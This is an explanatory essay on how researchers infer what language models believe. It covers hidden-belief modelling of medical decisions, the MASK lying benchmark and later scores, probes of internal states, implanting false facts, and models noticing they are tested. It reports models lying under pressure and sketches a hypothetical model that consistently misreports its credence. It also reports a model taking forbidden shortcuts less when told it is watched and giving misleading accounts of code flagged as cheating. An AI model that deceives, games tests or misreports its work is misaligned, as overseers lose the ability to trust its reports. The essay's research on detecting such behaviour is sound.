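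Three of the questions asked how likely something was, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. The model answered with a number, by choosing one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 described the stakes in one of three ways:

| Framing | What the model read | When it should act |
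|---|---|---|
| Bet | Accepting gains *r* points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise | *p* × *r* ≥ 1 − *p* |
| Error costs | Missing a sick patient is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy one | *p* × *r* ≥ 1 − *p* |
| Threshold | Screen if the chance of disease is at least 1/(*r* + 1) | *p* ≥ 1/(*r* + 1) |

These amount to the same decision for someone who cares only about the average result. Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

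They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. If *P* is the probability that the model chooses to act in response to question *j*, their equation is

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β × log[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

where α and β have their own values for each question. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, so α and β together give its threshold. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the threshold is about 25%, and a model with a belief of 40% will act about 80% of the time. If α is 11 and β is 10, the threshold is the same but the choice is much sharper, and the model will act more than 99% of the time. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so a higher belief must always make action more likely.

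For the numerical report, they assumed a spread of possible answers whose average is *z*:

report ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ).

A larger φ (phi) means the reports fall closer to *z*. For example, if *z* is 0.3 and φ is 24, the reports have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Letting the reports vary around *z* allows for the rounding and random error that cause a sincere report to fail Yamin and colleagues' first test. The method also assumes the reports are right on average, so if a model exaggerated every probability, the estimate of *z* would be exaggerated too.

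### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the equations from most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. When a highly capable model answered a question differently in two cases, the predictions put the two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

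The equations also worked for kinds of questions they hadn't been fitted to. An observer who had studied a strong model's bets and threshold decisions could predict how it would respond to penalties for errors. Equations fitted to two domains could also predict decisions in the third. We wouldn't expect them to transfer this well if they only summarized the answers in one domain. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between belief and choice, brought no detectable improvement.

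For the best models, the numerical report alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking only for this number loses little when predicting what a strong model will do. For weak models, the number was a less accurate measure of the model's belief, and that belief was less closely related to the model's choices.

The strongest models also mostly followed the thresholds in their instructions, no matter how Smolin and Wilder described the stakes. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, possibly because of risk aversion. A shifted threshold could also lead a model to take the wrong side of a bet, as models often did in Pal and colleagues' study, even if it based its report and its bet on the same belief.

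Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions contained information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief, and found that the decisions of highly capable models contained little. This fits the idea that error in individual reports caused many of the failures in the medical study, though the models and most of the tasks were different.

### Whose belief it is

A model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, so it isn't obvious what holds the belief that *z* measures. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. One is the model itself, meaning the fixed set of numbers that training produced and every conversation uses. Another is a *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate, because successive parts of a conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip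 may handle many conversations at once.

What counts as incoherence depends on which candidate is right. If a model gives the same patient a 20% chance of kidney disease in one conversation and a 40% chance in another, the two estimates are a contradiction if they come from a single believer, but only a disagreement if they come from two.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of this disagreement comes from the reasoning a model happens to produce. They selected 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five separate times, which gave 750 reports per model and domain. About half of the variance among reports on the same case came from differences in the model's reasoning. If the reports on one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points, reports that followed the same reasoning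 would typically have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

In a further experiment, they took 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each piece. Answers predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they were given after the same piece of reasoning. Answers given after different reasoning about the same case usually still predicted each other somewhat.

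Copies of a model therefore seem to start with similar beliefs and diverge as they reason. We can reasonably say that the model learned general views about kidney disease in training and forms a new estimate for a particular patient in each conversation. To compare a statement with an action, a researcher should let the model reason first, then ask one copy for the statement and another for the action, with both copies sharing that reasoning. Yamin and colleagues asked for reports and decisions in separate conversations, which probably made the reports and decisions look less consistent than they would have been in one conversation.

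The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation contains a lasting believer, because he thinks little besides the transcript carries over from one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because the model saves information as it processes each token, or piece of text, and later steps can retrieve it. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier text, each carrying 128 numbers. A later step can therefore use a conclusion the model reached while reading, for example, a patient's age, even if the model never wrote it down.

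Beliefs might also belong to a *persona*, a character the model adopts. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it act like an evil character in unrelated conversations. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder asks whether to treat a model that can play several characters as a platform simulating several agents, or as one agent with its own beliefs beneath the characters. The 16 questions can't settle this, because Smolin and Wilder didn't ask the models to play different characters.

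### What good prediction proves

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a form of interpretationism similar to Dennett's to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the attributed beliefs and desires have to predict behavior well, be coherent and fairly simple, and not divide the system into too many believers. A model as a whole does badly by this standard because it behaves so differently from one conversation to another.

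Goldstein briefly defended the view in a comment on a Substack post by pauldfr. Tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology, and nobody calls them only "as if" objects. Goldstein argued that beliefs likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behavior, even if nobody finds a corresponding structure inside the system. Goldstein also thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that much of the talk about role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

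If Goldstein and Lederman are right, Smolin and Wilder's results are close to direct evidence that the strongest models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. But a simple medical calculator could produce similar results. Suppose it adds points for age and blood pressure, converts the total into a probability, and recommends screening whenever the probability is above a threshold the doctor enters. A single number would predict all its answers perfectly, and the calculator would also pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests.

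*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the same worry about thermometers and gives Dennett's answer that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. The points formula explains everything the calculator does, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to it. Nobody has a comparable formula for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, and the calculator would not help in a game of Werewolf.

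Wilder agrees that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Any behavior also fits some combination of beliefs and desires, if they are strange enough, so describing a system in those terms is useful only if the description includes a standard for how a rational agent would behave. Requiring β to be positive is a modest standard of this kind.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* offers one way to do this, by treating a persona as a fictional character that the model generates, without assuming that the model has the character's mental states. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from what he believes, although he doesn't exist. Likewise, a model's 16 answers might fit together because the model writes a consistent character.

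Others think that a model has a belief only if some internal state functions as one. Predicting the model's behavior accurately wouldn't satisfy them, because it doesn't show what produced the behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as behavior, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

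For many purposes, the disagreement makes no practical difference. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for whatever makes a system interpretable as believing something, and leaves open whether it is a real belief. One commenter on Hullman's post compared research on models to the economist John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. The commenter pointed out that this kind of analysis uses only Zurcher's decisions and doesn't require talking to him or even knowing that he is human. A hospital that wants to know when a model will recommend screening can use the model's quasi-belief in the same way.

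### A consistent deceiver

The tests can't rule out deliberate deception, as Yamin and colleagues say of their own. A deceiver can meet their two conditions without acting on its false reports. Suppose a model always reports a third of its credence, so that 30% becomes 10%, and diagnoses patients when its real credence is at least 30%. Each report still corresponds to one real credence, so the decisions add no information to the reports. The share of patients it diagnoses also rises with the report. To an observer, it would look like a sincere model that diagnoses at 10% because it is very worried about missing a case. As with the war ticket, the decisions alone can't separate the credence from the stakes.

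Smolin and Wilder's threshold questions make this lie harder to maintain. Suppose the model thinks a patient has a 30% chance of disease but reports 10%. If it is told to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance, it has to either screen the patient, which contradicts its report, or act as if the chance were 10%. To avoid detection, it would have to act on the false number in every bet, threshold and error-cost question. The copies couldn't communicate, but they could stay consistent if each one divided its credence by three.

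The inferred belief would then be 10%. An interpretationist might say that the model really believed this, unless it acted on 30% in another situation, such as when it thought nobody was testing it. Comparing the model's reports with the patients' actual diagnoses might show that the reports were three times too low, but a sincere model could make the same mistake.

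## When a model's report may be insincere, and what its internal states add

A false report can be a lie or an honest mistake, and checking it against the facts doesn't show which. A model that puts the US poverty rate in 2020 below 5% is wrong, because the rate was 11.4%. It is lying only if it believes the rate was higher and intends someone to accept the false figure. A researcher therefore has to find out what the model believes before calling its statement a lie.

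### Asking first, then applying pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around this distinction. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim that researchers can check, such as the poverty figure. In one conversation, the model answers a neutral question about the claim. In another, it has a reason to say something false, such as having to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.

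The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions whose answers should fit. They credit the model with a belief only if its answers are consistent. Another language model then identifies what the response under pressure asserts. The response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but not if the model avoided committing itself or had no consistent belief. The pressure prompts never claim that new evidence has appeared, since that could change the model's belief.

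Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model clearly stated its belief under pressure more than 46% of the time, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27% of cases. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time.

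Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain part of the honesty result. Suppose a large and a small model both lie in half of the examples where they have a consistent belief. If the large model has such a belief in 90% of examples and the small one in 60%, they will lie in 45% and 30% of all examples. The large model will look less honest even though both lie equally often when they have a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

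### Scores in 2026

Newer models have much lower lie rates, but developers have also changed the test. The figures below come from three *system cards*, documents that developers publish about new models. Two are xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which also cover earlier Grok models. The third is Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

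| Model | Share of lies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.6% | MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

In MASK-Rectified, a false statement doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Both the models and the scoring changed between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from greater honesty.

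The new rule is reasonable for some of the examples. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public ranking, some prompts directly ask the model to contradict its belief. These make up 15% to 25% of most categories and about half of the prompts that ask for disinformation. A model that obeys such a request isn't deceiving the person who made it, but it may be helping that person deceive others. Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that someone could plausibly be misled, but they didn't test whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

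A model can also lie less for reasons other than a greater regard for the truth. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4 because it followed instructions better, and gave the same reason for the newer model's greater vulnerability to system prompts that encouraged misuse.

The highest honesty scores in Scale Labs' ranking are about 96%, but the score counts every response that isn't a lie. Roughly 25% to 35% of responses are evasions or cases where the model had no clear belief, so a model with a score of 96% may have stated its belief under pressure in only 60% to 70% of the examples. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's replication, reports that two of seven newer models were much more honest than the old trend would predict, while most of the others still fitted it.

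### Is the neutral answer a belief?

Removing the pressure to lie doesn't guarantee a sincere answer. Suppose a company trains a model to insist that the company's products are safe. The model will answer a neutral question the same way it answers under pressure, so it will pass as honest even if it has learned elsewhere that the products are dangerous.

Consistent answers also don't show how confident a model is. A model that barely leans toward yes may say yes every time, and if it said no under pressure, it would be counted as lying, just like a model that had been certain. A model that says yes 60% of the time will still give the same answer three times in a row in 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³), though the two related questions should rule out many of these accidental matches.

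Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o about its own responses, with a question meant to take it out of any role it had been playing. After they excluded evasive responses, GPT-4o's account of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognize the statements as false, but weaker evidence that it was relying on that knowledge when it made them, because it might have noticed the errors only on rereading.

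The neutral answer is most convincing when the model also relies on it elsewhere. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveler there when asked the way to the French capital. But it might recite a poverty statistic without ever using it elsewhere. For claims like the statistic, Smolin and Wilder's approach of treating any single answer as an imperfect measurement of a belief seems safer.

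### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a belief in a model's internal activity. As a model reads a statement, it turns each token into long lists of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the statement is true. A common kind multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

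*P*(true) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*), where *t* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. Researchers choose the weights that work best on statements they have labeled true or false, then test the probe on new statements. If the probe does well, the model's activity contains information about which statements are true.

Early probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared this to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are tiny by today's standards. These are the shares of questions that the models and the probes got right:

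| Questions | GPT-2 XL's answers | Probe of GPT-2 XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe of GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True and false claims | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues found three sources of disagreement between a model's answers and a probe of its internal states. In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer confidently while the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give "yes" a probability of 95% and the probe might give it 45%, which is hardly evidence that the model secretly believes the answer is no. In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe do well on different questions. Both are confident only in what they called "deception", where the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. They took that name from earlier work and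 didn't mean that the models intended to deceive anyone.

Deception in this sense was common only for the true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. Elsewhere, most disagreements occurred when either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, not from detecting answers that the models had concealed.

Two further results make hidden knowledge a less likely explanation. Combining the model's answer with the probe's was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. This wouldn't happen if the probe read the model's real belief and the answer were only a distortion of it. The probes had also been trained on labeled examples, while the models answered without such training. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it was more accurate than the original model's probe by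 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on the true and false claims, but 1.7 points less accurate on general questions.

More recent probes are designed to detect deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold of a probe of Llama 3.3 70B so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests, but they didn't consider this good enough for a robust defense. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. Training such a probe also requires examples of deception, so someone must first decide when a model is saying something it doesn't believe.

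### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for calling a model's internal state a belief. The first is *accuracy*. The state should usually match the facts on subjects the model has had a good chance to learn about, though a belief can be false. The second is *coherence*. If the state indicates that "Paris is in France" is probably true, it should indicate that "Paris is not in France" is probably false.

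*Uniformity* requires the state to work in the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work for chemistry. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes failed to generalize in very basic ways. Some worked on plain statements but did badly when a "not" was added to them. We would expect this failure from a probe that had learned to recognize sentences resembling those in an encyclopedia.

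The last standard, *use*, requires that the model rely on the state when it produces its output. A probe alone can't establish this, as Liu and colleagues warn, because the model may not use the feature that the probe detects. Similarly, someone's handwriting may reveal their age, but they don't consult their age to form the letters.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the output changes. When Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma less confident, it declined more questions. Ren and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two Llama 2 models toward the pattern produced by a request for honesty, which raised their honesty scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Adding a request for honesty to the prompt instead raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. The adjustment shows that the pattern affects what the models say, but the pattern concerns honesty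 in general, not a belief about any particular fact.

Testing whether a model uses an internal state brings back the problem of inferring beliefs from behavior. Suppose a researcher changes the state that seems to represent whether a bridge is open, so that it indicates "closed", and the model still plans a route across the bridge. The state may not be a belief, or the model may not care whether the route works. Still, the researcher has an advantage over someone watching Ramsey's traveller, because a precise enough change alters the suspected belief without changing what the model wants. If the route then changes, a change in what the model wants can't be the cause.

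### Teaching a model something false

To test their methods, researchers usually have to guess what a model believes, but they can reduce the guesswork by teaching it something false. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tried several ways of implanting false facts in language models. The most successful was to have a language model write many documents that treated a false claim as true, then train the model they were studying on them.

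Besides asking the model whether the implanted claim was true, the researchers gave it tasks several steps removed from the claim, challenged it directly, and asked it to scrutinize its own answer. They also used probes to compare its internal activity for the claim with its activity for things it had learned normally.

Suppose the false claim is that a certain bridge has closed. A model that only repeats the claim will say the bridge is closed when asked, but may still send a delivery van across it. Schwitzgebel's driver makes the same mistake by driving toward the bridge despite knowing about the closure. A model that has taken in the claim more deeply will choose another route even if nobody mentions the bridge.

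Training on documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary knowledge. Stating the claim in a prompt didn't, and neither did directly editing the parts of a model thought to store a fact. Even training on documents often failed for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Beliefs in those claims were easier to overturn and could be distinguished from ordinary knowledge with the probes.

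These experiments are valuable because researchers have a record of what the model was taught. If it repeats the claim about the bridge, they know where the error came from and don't need to suppose that the model is hiding the truth. But the model may have learned only that documents of a certain kind describe the bridge as closed. That would explain why it says the bridge is closed when asked directly, but not why it plans a detour in an unrelated task. The unrelated tasks are therefore the most informative part of the test.

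Giving up a claim under challenge is harder to interpret, because a sincere believer should also respond to good evidence. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) challenged four models' opinions on 12 health claims, citing sources that ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The models hardly changed their opinions on clearly false claims but were easier to persuade about exaggerated or overly absolute ones. In two of the models, measures of internal uncertainty weakly predicted how much their opinions changed. The best correlations were 0.18 and 0.19, so each measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

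### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

A model's belief that it is being tested can affect the result of any of these experiments. The model might tell the truth because it suspects researchers are watching, or say something false because it thinks no real person will be misled. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which could reveal that a scenario was made up.

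The most obvious sign that a model suspects a test is a written remark. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9% of its audits, compared with 10% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. The company noted that a model could be aware of a test without mentioning it. A remark also doesn't show that the suspicion affected the model's behavior, since a model could mention a test and then act as it would have otherwise.

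A change in behavior is separate evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Adding this line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since peralice ran the comparison on a single task, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

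Fable 5.2's response suggests that it wasn't already sure it was in a test, since the line would otherwise have added no information. But the response doesn't show how likely the model had thought a test was. A model that was certain no one was testing it might take the shortcut 34% of the time, and so might one that thought a test was fairly likely but was more tempted by the shortcut. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Fable 5.1's result is even harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line, already assumed it was in a test, or not cared whether it was.

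peralice also found a case where Fable 5.2's account of its work was misleading. On other tasks, an automatic grader had marked some of its solutions as cheating, and its explanations made this look like the grader's mistake. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described, which changed what the solutions did. Someone who trusted the explanations would have rated the model as more honest than it was. Calling them lies would still require evidence that the model knew what its code contained.

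Internal activity can reveal a suspicion that a model neither writes down nor clearly acts on. For its Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review transcripts of its behavioral audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

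| Model | Transcripts where readings tied test awareness to a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures aren't comparable with xAI's 9%, because the models, the audits and the definitions of awareness all differ. They also don't show how the models would have behaved if they hadn't suspected a test. cheema criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of whether test awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge who connects a reading to a choice is making an interpretation, much like an observer who infers a belief from a bet. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness, rerunning the audit and comparing the model's choices.
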